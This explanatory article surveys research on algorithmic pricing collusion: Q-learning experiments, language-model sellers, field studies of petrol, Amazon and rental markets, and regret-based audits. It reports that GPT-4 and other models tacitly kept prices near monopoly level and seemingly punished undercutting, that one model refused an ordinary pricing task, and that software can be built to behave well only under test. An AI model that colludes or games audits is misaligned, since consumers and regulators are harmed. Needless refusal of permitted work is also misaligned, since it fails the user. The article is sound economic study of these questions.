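This profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. Two sellers who both charge 1.78 have a gain of about 87%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of exploration, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs could communicate only through prices, and nothing in their code referred to the rival's profit.

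### The forced price cut

A seller may charge a high price by mistake, because it never found out that a lower one would earn more. Economists therefore reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain through reward and punishment, so that anyone who undercuts the others ends up worse off. At a price of 1.78, for example, a seller who cuts to about 1.60 earns 36 instead of 32 for one period, while the rival's earnings fall to 22. The cut is profitable unless the rival's response wipes out the gain.

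Calvano and colleagues tested directly how one pricing program responds when the other cuts its price. After a pair of programs had settled into stable behavior, they forced one to charge the most profitable short-run price for a single period. On average, the other program cut its price too, and both prices stayed low for a while before returning to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, the other program's next price was about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less discounted profit than it would have without the cut.

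After small cuts, both sellers went below the forced price before recovering. This was the most telling pattern, because a system that merely drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away first.

The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Sellers without memory can't react to a price cut, and their profit gain was only slightly above 12%, a level that the coarse price grid alone could produce. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.35, who care little about later losses, had a profit gain of 16%. But the gain rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which Calvano and colleagues think happened because the discount factor also changes how fast the program learns. If so, at least some of the high prices in such experiments come from the learning process rather than from any strategy.

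### Sellers run by language models

Critics such as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) doubted that companies would use Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training and competitors might exploit it. A language model, by contrast, comes already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave one the same task in the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026).

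In each of 300 periods, each seller's model received its product's cost, its own sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods. It also received the notes it had written to itself the period before. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions gave long-run profit as the top priority. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or that the rival was a computer.

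The researchers first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. Claude 2.1 declined to set prices in two of its three runs. The researchers then ran GPT-4 against itself with two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the seller shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over 21 runs each, both versions led to supracompetitive prices. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The average price with the second was 1.69.

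The added sentence gave GPT-4 no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked it whether undercutting sells more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either version of the prompt. Both versions also gave it the same goal, so the price changed because of the difference in emphasis.

Changing the goal, by contrast, barely affected prices. A rewrite of the second version said that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, because a seller that cares less about later profit has less to fear from later punishment. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before the rewrite. The model's notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, possibly because the new instruction drew attention to the future. An observer who saw only the prices could not have told that the goal had changed.

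#### Were the notes more than talk?

Fish and colleagues tested whether the seller's notes affected its prices. They returned to points in the first 13 periods of each run, replaced the seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered it by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the seller's other notes, but the erasure can't fully explain the results, because it was the same in both cases and the effects had opposite signs.

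The evidence that the models punish price cuts is more limited. Under the profit-focused instructions, a change of 1 in the rival's price was associated with a change of 0.10 in the seller's next price in the same direction, compared with 0.02 under the other instructions. These estimates come from a regression on prices that the sellers chose themselves, so something else could have moved both prices. They fit a punishment strategy, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment that forces a price cut and so rules out that possibility.

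#### Newer models and other settings

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The average profit was 27.2, 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, whereas GPT-4 had come close to 100%. The change of model may explain the difference, but the researchers also changed how they supplied the instructions and the memory. Their follow-up work in 2025 found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

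Sellers with different instructions also kept prices high when matched against each other, but the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. In simulated auctions for an item worth the same to both bidders, each GPT-4 bidder made a profit of 11.5% of the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

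*Institutional AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose quantities instead of prices, and divided several product markets between them without communicating. Models that can send messages may use them to collude, as they did in a 2026 test by Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues cite. Asking a model about its intentions in advance is little help. In October 2024, for example, ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help them collude with other sellers.

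### High prices by mistake

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found high prices among simulated sellers that could not have been punishing each other, because their programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. Two sellers offered identical goods that cost 2 to make, and customers bought from the cheaper one at any price up to 10. Competition should have brought the price down to 2.13 at most. The median price across 100 runs was 8.34, and the lowest was 5.06.

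The cause is the fourth step of Q-learning, which corrects only the entry for the price just charged. Suppose both sellers charge 8 and split the market, so that each earns 3. If one charged 7.90 instead, it would win every customer and earn 5.90. But its program may have tried 7.90 only when the rival charged even less, and so sold nothing. If repeated failures have lowered the entry for 7.90 to 1, the program will keep charging 8 and never correct that entry.

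Asker and colleagues then had the programs calculate, after each period, what every other price would have earned. Prices fell to 2.13 within about 105 periods. Even a program given only the information that demand falls as price rises did much better than one that relied on extra random exploration. A real company's software would presumably use at least that information, which makes the most extreme results look unrealistic.

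Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two sets of programs explore differently. The programs of Asker and colleagues explore mechanically, because they start with entries higher than any possible profit. Each price they try earns less than its entry implies, so they move on to another. The reply argues that Q-learning with random exploration finds genuinely collusive strategies. The 2020 experiments give this some support, because sellers in them with inflated starting entries and no random exploration reached almost the full monopoly profit. But the reply doesn't resolve the problem, because Asker and colleagues also tried random exploration, and it lowered prices only a little. When they gave sellers a memory and a concern for the future, they still found that much of the price increase had nothing to do with punishment.

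Other critics have questioned the forced price cut itself. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) summarizes several of them. Abada and Lambin attribute the seemingly collusive results to a lack of exploration. Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning sellers punish price rises as well as cuts, even after settling on prices below the competitive level. A cartel has no obvious reason to punish a price rise. Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper contains a similar pattern. In the run they mapped in detail, almost any departure from the usual prices, by one seller or both, led both sellers to charge low prices before prices recovered.

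Such indiscriminate punishment still deters price cuts, and the profit calculations confirm that cutting was unprofitable. But it weakens the claim that the programs had learned to protect a high price. A forced price rise is therefore a good control. If the response to a rise looks the same as the response to a cut, the price drop alone doesn't show a strategy of specifically punishing undercutting.

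Other changes to the experiment also help distinguish punishment from error. Removing the sellers' memory should lower prices if punishment was keeping them high, but not if the sellers had merely failed to learn. More exploration, or information about what other prices would have earned, should correct a mistake but would not necessarily end a successful punishment strategy. The experimenter can also calculate each seller's best response to the other's fixed strategy. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, both sellers were playing a best response in about half the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of the available profit. A seller stuck at 8 in the example gives up almost half.

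Both explanations can be true in the same market, and an outsider usually can't run any of these tests. Someone who saw only a steady price of 8 couldn't tell whether the seller kept it there to avoid retaliation or because it had misjudged its market.

### New rivals and separate clocks

Pricing programs that have learned to keep prices high together may not do so with new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, likewise found that collusion broke down when they rematched sellers and left their strategies fixed. An investigator who tested a company's software against a stand-in rival could therefore see competitive prices even if the software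 keeps prices high in its own market.

Most simulations also make both sellers set their prices at the same time, though few shops do this. Conjeaud and colleagues had each seller set its price at random times and varied how often the two sellers' times coincided.

For sellers without memory, high prices depended on updating at the same time. Suppose each seller can charge only a high or a low price. While both charge the low price, profits are poor and the value for "low" falls in both sellers' tables. If the sellers update together, they tend to switch to the high price at about the same time, earn more, and stay there for a while. Banchio and Mantegazza had identified this kind of coupling earlier. If the sellers update on separate clocks, the first to switch earns little because its rival still charges the low price, so it switches back. Conjeaud and colleagues trained two sellers on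 a shared clock and then separated the clocks. The sellers failed to return to high prices together and ended up undercutting each other most of the time.

For sellers that remember prices, the outcome depended on which rival prices they could see. Sellers that saw the rival's current price kept profits high even when they never updated at the same time, and they consistently punished price cuts. Sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update achieved this only when they updated almost simultaneously. When each updated on its own schedule, their profits were barely above those of sellers choosing at random, and their reactions to a price cut were hard to tell from those of untrained programs. So two shops with identical code and the same objective could settle at very different prices depending on whether they collect each other's prices from the web in real time.

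### When a platform decides what customers see

On a marketplace such as Amazon, a recommender decides which products customers see, which affects how much a seller earns at each price. Suppose the platform can show only one product. Seller A charges $12 and 40% of viewers would buy; seller B charges $10 for an equally good product and 45% would buy. Showing A brings in $4.80 per viewer and showing B brings in $4.50, so a recommender that maximizes revenue shows A, and A's pricing software learns that a high price is profitable. If the recommender instead maximizes the benefit to consumers, it shows B, and A's software learns that a high price loses customers.

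Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, estimated from real data how consumers search through a list of products. They then simulated Q-learning sellers and compared recommenders with different objectives against a random display. The recommender that maximized revenue raised prices, and the one that maximized consumer benefit lowered them. When they mixed the two goals, prices moved steadily with the weight on each.

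Showing more products did not always help consumers, even under the recommender designed to benefit them. With a longer list, an expensive product still appears and some consumers buy it, so the platform has less power to discipline its seller. The effect was strongest where products differed a lot in style or taste.

The sellers' coded objective was the same throughout. If prices rose after the platform changed its recommender's objective, an analyst who looked only at the sellers would probably suspect their pricing software.

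### One objective, many prices

Every seller in the table below maximized its own profit. Their objectives differed only in how much weight they gave to later profit. The last column gives the profit gain, where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit under monopoly. The markets are not identical, so small differences in profit gain mean little.

| Experiment | Type of seller | Profit gain |
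|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning, values the future | 85% |
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning, values the future little | 16% |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4, profit-focused wording | close to 100% |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4, wording about undercutting | 55% |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4, same but prefers earlier profit | 52% |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-5.2, profit-focused wording | 43% |
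| Asker and colleagues | No memory, learns only from the price charged | 79% (median run) |
| Asker and colleagues | No memory, learns about every price | 0% |

Sellers programmed only to maximize their own profit can produce the prices of a cartel, a single owner, or ordinary competition. Prices are evidence of conduct, which is how firms set prices in relation to one another, from full competition to joint profit maximization. Joint profit may be a fair description of the effective objective of two sellers that have settled near the monopoly price, but nobody programmed them to maximize it.

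A forced price cut could distinguish some of these cases. Suppose one company owned both products and had coded its software to maximize their combined profit. If somebody overrode one price for a single period, the software would then return both prices straight to 1.92, because demand would be unchanged and there would be nobody to punish. The sellers that Calvano and colleagues trained went through a price war before raising prices again. In a real market, a rival willing to lose some money could try such a cut, but researchers mostly have to wait for sellers to change prices for their own reasons. Even a clear price war wouldn't show whether the software had learned to retaliate, since a programmer who wanted to keep prices up could have coded the same response by hand.

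## What can market prices reveal about the pricing algorithms behind them?

In a simulated market, the experimenters know what each product costs to make, so they can tell whether a price is above the competitive level. Outsiders in a real market usually see the price but not the cost, and the same price can result from high costs with strong competition or low costs with no competition.

### One price, three explanations

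Suppose the demand for a product is $P = 100 - Q$, where $P$ is the price and $Q$ is the number of units buyers want at that price. The price is 70, so buyers take 30 units. A perfectly competitive industry charges what the last unit costs, so that unit would have to cost 70. A monopolist with a unit cost of 40 would also charge 70. So would two identical firms with a unit cost of 55 under Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses its output while taking the other's as given.

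One formula covers all three cases. To sell one more unit, an industry has to lower its price, and it then earns less on the units it would have sold anyway. The conduct parameter $\theta$ measures how much of that loss the firms take into account:

$$P + \theta\, Q\, \frac{dP}{dQ} = MC,$$

where $MC$ is marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The parameter is 0 under competition, ½ with two Cournot firms, and 1 for a monopoly or a perfect cartel. In the example the equation becomes $70 - 30\theta = MC$, which gives costs of 70, 55 and 40.

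If demand changes to $P = 130 - 2Q$, buyers still want 30 units at 70, but a price rise reduces sales by only half as much as before. The competitive industry still charges 70, while the Cournot pair raises its price to 80 and the monopolist to 85. The new price therefore distinguishes the three explanations without data on the firms' costs.

Bresnahan (1982) proposed this idea in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* and also showed why a simple increase in demand is not enough. Suppose demand grows to $P = 120 - Q$. The monopolist raises its price from 70 to 80, but so does a competitive industry with marginal cost $40 + Q$. Someone who doesn't know the shape of the cost curve can't tell the two apart. If demand instead rotates to $P = 130 - 2Q$, the competitive price stays at 70 while the monopolist's price rises to 85.

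In general, let marginal cost be $c_0 + c_1 Q$ and let the demand curve have slope $-b$. Then

$$P = c_0 + (c_1 + \theta b)\,Q.$$

As long as $b$ stays the same, the analyst can estimate only the sum $c_1 + \theta b$. When $b$ changes, the sum changes by $\theta$ times as much, so the analyst can separate cost ($c_1$) from conduct ($\theta$).

A change in slope alone doesn't help either. If the number of customers doubles and their tastes stay the same, demand becomes $P = 100 - Q/2$, and all three industries still charge 70:

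| Conduct | Unit cost that fits | Price at $100 - Q$ | Price at $100 - Q/2$ | Price at $130 - 2Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Two Cournot firms | 55 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 70 | 70 | 85 |

Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, proved that this holds generally. They also showed that a condition economists had long relied on, which Lawrence Lau published alongside Bresnahan's paper, was wrong. Apart from one special case, conduct can be identified exactly when outside influences on demand can change both its intercept and its slope.

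An analyst therefore needs prices, quantities, and a factor that rotates demand without affecting costs, such as the price of a substitute. Estimating the demand curve also takes a factor that moves costs without affecting demand. The analyst doesn't need cost or profit records, but the theory has to be right. Matsumura and Otani discuss Corts's 1999 argument that the estimate can be wrong when firms sustain high prices through repeated interaction. For a cartel held together by the threat of retaliation, the estimate may be well away from 1. This weakness is a problem for studying pricing software, because many people suspect that such software learns to retaliate.

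Many economists now compare two fully specified models instead of estimating $\theta$. Each model implies a markup, and subtracting the markup from the price gives an implied cost. Under the correct model, implied costs should not respond to factors that affect only demand. In the example, an analyst who wrongly assumed that the monopoly was a competitive industry would conclude that unit costs had jumped from 70 to 85 just when demand rotated. Bresnahan tested rival models of American carmakers in *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) and found that collusion fit the data for 1954 and 1956, while competition fit the data for 1955. Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues warn in *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) that such a test has no power when the chosen factors are weak, and they provide a way to check for this.

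As with the simulated sellers, even a perfect test of conduct would not reveal the coded objective.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the data on to price-comparison services. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices for the first empirical study of what happens when many competitors adopt pricing software. Trade publications suggested that such software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record showed which stations bought it, so the researchers had to infer adoption from the prices.

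Two of them describe the method in an article with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023). They looked for abrupt changes in four features of each station's pricing:

- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of its response to competitors' changes
- its response to shocks in the price of crude oil
- its response to local weather

A statistical test identified the week with the clearest break in each feature. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits the trade reports.

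Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they have better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that headquarters often help stations pay for new technology, and that a decision at headquarters doesn't depend on conditions at any one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

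Pricing software might raise margins by forecasting demand better rather than by weakening competition. Better forecasts would also help a station with no competitors, which has nobody to collude with, but Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station did. Better forecasts should also help a station that is the only adopter in its market, so this comparison is the strongest evidence in the study that the software weakened competition.

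A 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* reports that margins in two-station markets did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues interpret this delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn tacit collusion. If they are right, the software learned from far fewer decisions than the simulated Q-learning sellers typically needed. A station that set a new price every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions in a year. Commercial software may learn faster because it is first trained on historical data. But the delay could also have a more ordinary cause, such as managers overriding the recommendations at first.

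Once all the stations in a market had adopted the pricing software, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but their response to price increases did not change. This resembles the punishment of undercutting in the experiments, but a price-matching policy would produce the same pattern, and Shell had introduced one in Germany in 2015, before the software spread.

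The main weakness is that adoption is inferred. The 2021 draft used three features instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters, so the count depends a lot on the definition. The estimated increase in margins for two-station markets where both adopted also changed, from 28% in a 2020 version by Assad and co-authors to 38% in the 2021 draft, although the pattern across types of market stayed the same. One of the four features is the speed of response to competitors, so some change in that response is built into the definition of an adopter, though the difference between cuts and rises is not. A headquarters that promoted the software might also have changed its pricing policy at the same time.

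The draft treats a station as a monopolist if it is the only one in its ZIP code, which misclassifies stations that have a competitor just across the boundary. That error probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are, so it is unlikely to have created the result.

The study identifies a change in how stations respond to one another and, indirectly, a change in pricing technology. Its evidence on conduct is good, but it comes from comparing markets, not from testing rival models. The study can't identify what the pricing algorithms optimize. Clark and Ershov note that outsiders don't observe which software each station uses. Two stations with the same supplier might receive coordinated recommendations from one program, while two with different suppliers would have to reach high prices independently.

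### Sellers on Amazon and online pharmacies

On Amazon, several independent sellers can offer the same product, and one of them gets the "Buy Box", the panel with the main purchase button. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, looked for sellers that used pricing algorithms. According to Splinter's *How to not get screwed on Amazon*, their data covered more than 1,500 best-selling products over four months. They inferred that a seller used an algorithm if its price correlated closely with other prices for the same product.

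Amazon was much more likely to give the Buy Box to these sellers, even when they were not the cheapest. Wilson said in Website Magazine's *The Buy Box and Algorithmic Pricing in Focus* that 60% of them charged more than the lowest price. A seller that can win the Buy Box without the lowest price has less reason to undercut its competitors, so Amazon's algorithm, rather than the seller's own, may partly explain its price.

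This method detects pricing rules that respond to other sellers, but not rules that respond only to the seller's own stock. It can also make two sellers who pass on the same wholesale price changes look like a leader and a follower. It doesn't show how competitively sellers behave, because prices can follow each other closely at any level of profit.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares Amazon sellers before and after they started using repricing tools. Sellers who adopted a tool cut their prices by about 17%, and prices in their markets fell by almost 10%. So far, the software seems to intensify competition, although a seller may also buy a tool because a price war has already begun.

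Suppliers of the tools then developed "resetting" strategies to avoid these wars. Suppose two sellers of the same kettle both use a rule to charge one cent less than the other, but never less than $8.50. They soon reach $8.50. If one seller's tool jumps to $12 overnight, the other's rule will follow it to $11.99, and the slide begins again from there. Musolff found that such resets do succeed in coaxing competitors to raise their prices. (US regulators allege that Amazon's own Project Nessie also relied on rivals to follow its price rises.)

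An outsider can see a reset quite clearly in a price record, and can learn more from it than from ordinary undercutting. In a reset, a seller raises its price and gives up sales until its competitor follows, so its pricing algorithm must be doing something other than maximizing profit on the next sale. The record doesn't show whether the algorithm calculated future profits or followed a fixed schedule.

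Prices can also rise without resets or collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied more than 3.5 million hourly price observations from five large online retailers of allergy drugs such as Claritin and Zyrtec. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but some changed them much more often than others. The faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that depended on competitors' prices.

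A difference in reaction speed can raise both retailers' prices even when each maximizes only its own profit and neither punishes the other. Suppose two retailers have no costs, and each sells 60 units minus twice its own price in dollars plus the other's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $20 and earn $800. If one can instantly react to the other with its most profitable price, the slower retailer has less to gain from cutting its price because it knows its rival will cut too. The slower retailer then charges about $21.43 and earns $804, while the faster one charges $20.36 and earns $829.

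Brown and MacKay show that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. Their data directly identify when prices change and, with fair confidence, how firms respond to rivals, but the conclusion about price levels comes from a model. In a conduct test that compares only simultaneous competition with coordination, an analyst might mistake the effect of pricing speed for a small amount of coordination.

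Coordination between algorithms can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) combined simulations with data from Amazon, where sellers choose both a price and a bid for advertising. If shoppers look at only a few products, sellers depend heavily on advertisements, and learning algorithms can coordinate on lower bids. This reduces sellers' costs and can bring prices below the competitive level. If shoppers compare many products, prices rise above that level. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, typical shoppers scan just 15 products.

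The Amazon data fit this account, but according to slides by Zhao, algorithm use is again estimated from price correlations. The field evidence therefore relates estimated algorithm use to prices across product categories, and doesn't show that any particular group of sellers coordinated its bids.

### Software that recommends rents

American landlords buy software that recommends rents. In this market, researchers can link prices and quantities to the programs companies used, which the petrol and Amazon studies could not do. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected the names of adopters by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media, and matched them with annual rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which used pricing software. Nearly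 all adopters used one of two programs, RealPage's YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but kept running it separately.

Calder-Wang and Kim considered whether the software helps landlords respond faster to changes in demand or recommends the rents that maximize its users' joint profit. In a boom, either would lead adopters to charge higher rents and accept more empty apartments than other landlords. In a recession, responding faster would lead adopters to charge lower rents and fill more apartments than other landlords, while maximizing joint profit would still lead to higher rents and more empty apartments.

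Adopters charged less than comparable landlords and filled more apartments during the 2008–2010 recession. In the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. The recession results are strong evidence of responsiveness. They don't rule out coordination, which might have been present but too weak to offset the rent reductions.

The researchers then compared neighborhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Responsiveness alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, and so should unmeasured strong local demand. Wider use of the other program had no significant effect. Still, unmeasured differences in costs could produce the same pattern, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as the price of 70.

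Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the demand for apartments in ten cities. If only one typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its renters. If all the apartment buildings in the data raise their rents by 1%, they lose only about 1.3%, because a renter who leaves one building often moves to another. Landlords who maximize joint profit therefore choose higher rents than landlords who each maximize their own. Calder-Wang and Kim calculated the costs implied by each model of conduct and tested those costs against factors that should affect markups but not costs, such as how closely a building resembles its competitors in age and size.

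For 2009–2017, the test favored joint profit maximization over individual profit maximization among users of each program, with test statistics of 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO (values above 1.96 are significant). The finding held when the researchers treated each management company's buildings as a single firm. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. For 2018–2019, after the takeover, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from competition, though it did favor weaker degrees of coordination.

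Joint profit maximization added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim give the annual total as $1.5 billion, but $25 a month across 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.26 billion a year.

According to NLIHC, a housing coalition, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) puts the cost much higher, at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. Its method appendix shows that the estimate uses measures of renters' sensitivity from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. The report was designed to measure the cost of coordination, so it does not independently test whether coordination occurred.

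Others have asked whether the two models in Calder-Wang and Kim's test are the right ones. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in work presented in a PYMNTS article, consider what happens when landlords can't add apartments. A nearly full building has little room for renters leaving a more expensive building nearby, so landlords have less to gain from coordinating, which could explain why the $25 estimate is small. A landlord may also leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better offer, without coordinating with anyone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), considers another possibility, that pooled information changes rents even if every landlord competes.

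Of these field studies, Calder-Wang and Kim's comes closest to identifying conduct. Its data on adoption are more direct than the others', but they are annual, so they can't show how one landlord's rent responds to another's from week to week. The study also doesn't identify the objective coded into the software. RealPage says that its software uses pooled rent data to help estimate how sensitive demand is to price. The public description doesn't specify whether the software uses the response of demand to a rent increase at one building, which would maximize that client's profit, or the weaker response to an increase by all clients, which would maximize their joint profit.

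Software that aims only at each client's profit could also recommend rents close to the joint-profit level by mistake. Suppose it learns from months in which neighboring buildings all raised their rents together. Few renters will have left, since they had nowhere cheaper to go, so the software will estimate that renters barely respond to price and recommend high rents to every client. Calder-Wang and Kim list this kind of error as a possible explanation, along with learned collusion and an explicit instruction to maximize joint profit. They conclude that they can't tell which one produced the rents without access to the algorithm.

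## Can a regulator test for collusion from a pricing algorithm's records?

A regulator who suspects that pricing software keeps prices high can demand its source code and other material that an academic never sees. But the code of a neural network shows little about what it will charge, and inspecting it may expose trade secrets. The regulator could also run the software on made-up inputs, but these cover only a tiny part of the conditions it could face in a market, and a company can design a product to behave well under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore propose testing the records that the software produces while it sets real prices.

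US courts generally want evidence of an express agreement before they hold firms liable for collusion, partly because, as Judge Breyer put it in 1988, a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. The economist Mallesh Pai makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), that a regulator who can't point to a threat or an agreement struggles to object that prices "feel wrong". Hartline and his co-authors define and test for competitive behavior instead of collusion, and argue that regulators could require every seller to demonstrate it.

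### Forgone profit as evidence

A member of a cartel keeps its price high although it could earn more today by undercutting the others. It forgoes profit, and a seller that competes does not. Calibrated regret measures the forgone profit. It is the average extra profit a seller would have made by replacing each price it used, wherever it used it, with the best alternative. If $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ the quantity the seller would have sold at price $p$ given its rivals' prices in that round, and $c$ its unit cost, then

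$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is a rule such as "charge 6 whenever you charged 8". Hartline and colleagues call a seller non-collusive if this number shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate.

Suppose a seller always charges 8 and sells 1 unit per round, and at 6 it would have sold 3.

| Unit cost | Profit at 8 | Profit at 6 | Forgone per round |
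|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The seller looks collusive if its cost is 4 and competitive if its cost is 5 or more. The auditor may not know the cost, so the method computes the regret at every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure. If the auditor is sure the cost is between 3 and 4.5, the lowest regret is 1 and the seller looks collusive. If the range extends to 6, the lowest regret is 0 and the seller passes.

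The definition allows sellers' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and they may all charge more then without colluding. The definition also applies to each seller separately, so a seller can comply whatever its rivals do. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the overall pattern of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing any of its prices while the others kept theirs.

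### What the seller has to record

For this test, the auditor needs to know the price charged in every round, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the software would have chosen each possible price. Outsiders can usually collect only the price charged. The proposal is therefore not an outside audit, although the seller would not have to hand over its code.

The main difficulty is that nobody observes what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge, and the auditor uses the probabilities to work this out. Suppose the software picks its price at random in each round, charging 8 with 90% probability and 6 with 10%. Over 1,000 rounds, it sells 900 units in the roughly 900 rounds at 8, and 300 units in the roughly 100 rounds at 6. The auditor divides each sale by the probability of the price that produced it. The 900 units become 1,000, or 1 per round, and the 300 become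 3,000, or 3 per round. These are the sales the seller would have made at each price if it had charged that price throughout. If each unit costs 4, charging 6 instead of 8 would have raised profit from 4 to 6 in nine rounds out of ten, so the regret is 1.8 per round.

This works because chance decided when the seller charged 6. If a manager had cut the price only on busy days, the sales at 6 would have reflected the busy days as well as the price. (The auditor also has to trust that the software really drew its prices with the stated probabilities, which Hartline and colleagues think a seller could prove cryptographically.)

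The method can't estimate sales at a price that had no chance of appearing, so the 2024 version requires the software to give every price some probability in every round. A seller that always charges 8 fails, however competitive it is. It can fix this by occasionally picking a price at random, at a small cost in profit, but it then needs a great many rounds. With $k$ price levels, a maximum price $\bar p$, a minimum probability $\pi$ for each price, a permitted regret $r$ and an error rate $\alpha$, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

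$$T = 2\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2 \ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}.$$

The formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds for ten price levels, at most one sale per round, a minimum probability of 1% for each price, a permitted regret of 5% of the maximum price and an error rate of 5%. A seller that set a new price every second would need more than 200 years to complete them, and would set a tenth of its prices at random throughout.

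### Prices the seller never tried

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller use every price. A seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00. For a price that had no chance of appearing, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow. Sales never rise with price, so such a price couldn't have sold more than the nearest lower price that the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. These assumptions give the seller's pessimistic regret, the largest regret compatible with the record.

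Suppose our seller has a cost of 5 and uses both 8 and 6 but never 7. It earns 3 per round at either price. The auditor assumes that 7 would have sold as many units as 6, which is 3, for a profit of 6, and calculates a regret of 3. If 7 would really have sold only 1.5 units, for a profit of 3, the true regret is zero, but the seller still fails until it tries 7 and shows this. The paper accepts such cases because it puts the burden of proof on the seller. It also proves that no method can be more lenient about untried prices and still reliably catch every seller with lasting regret.

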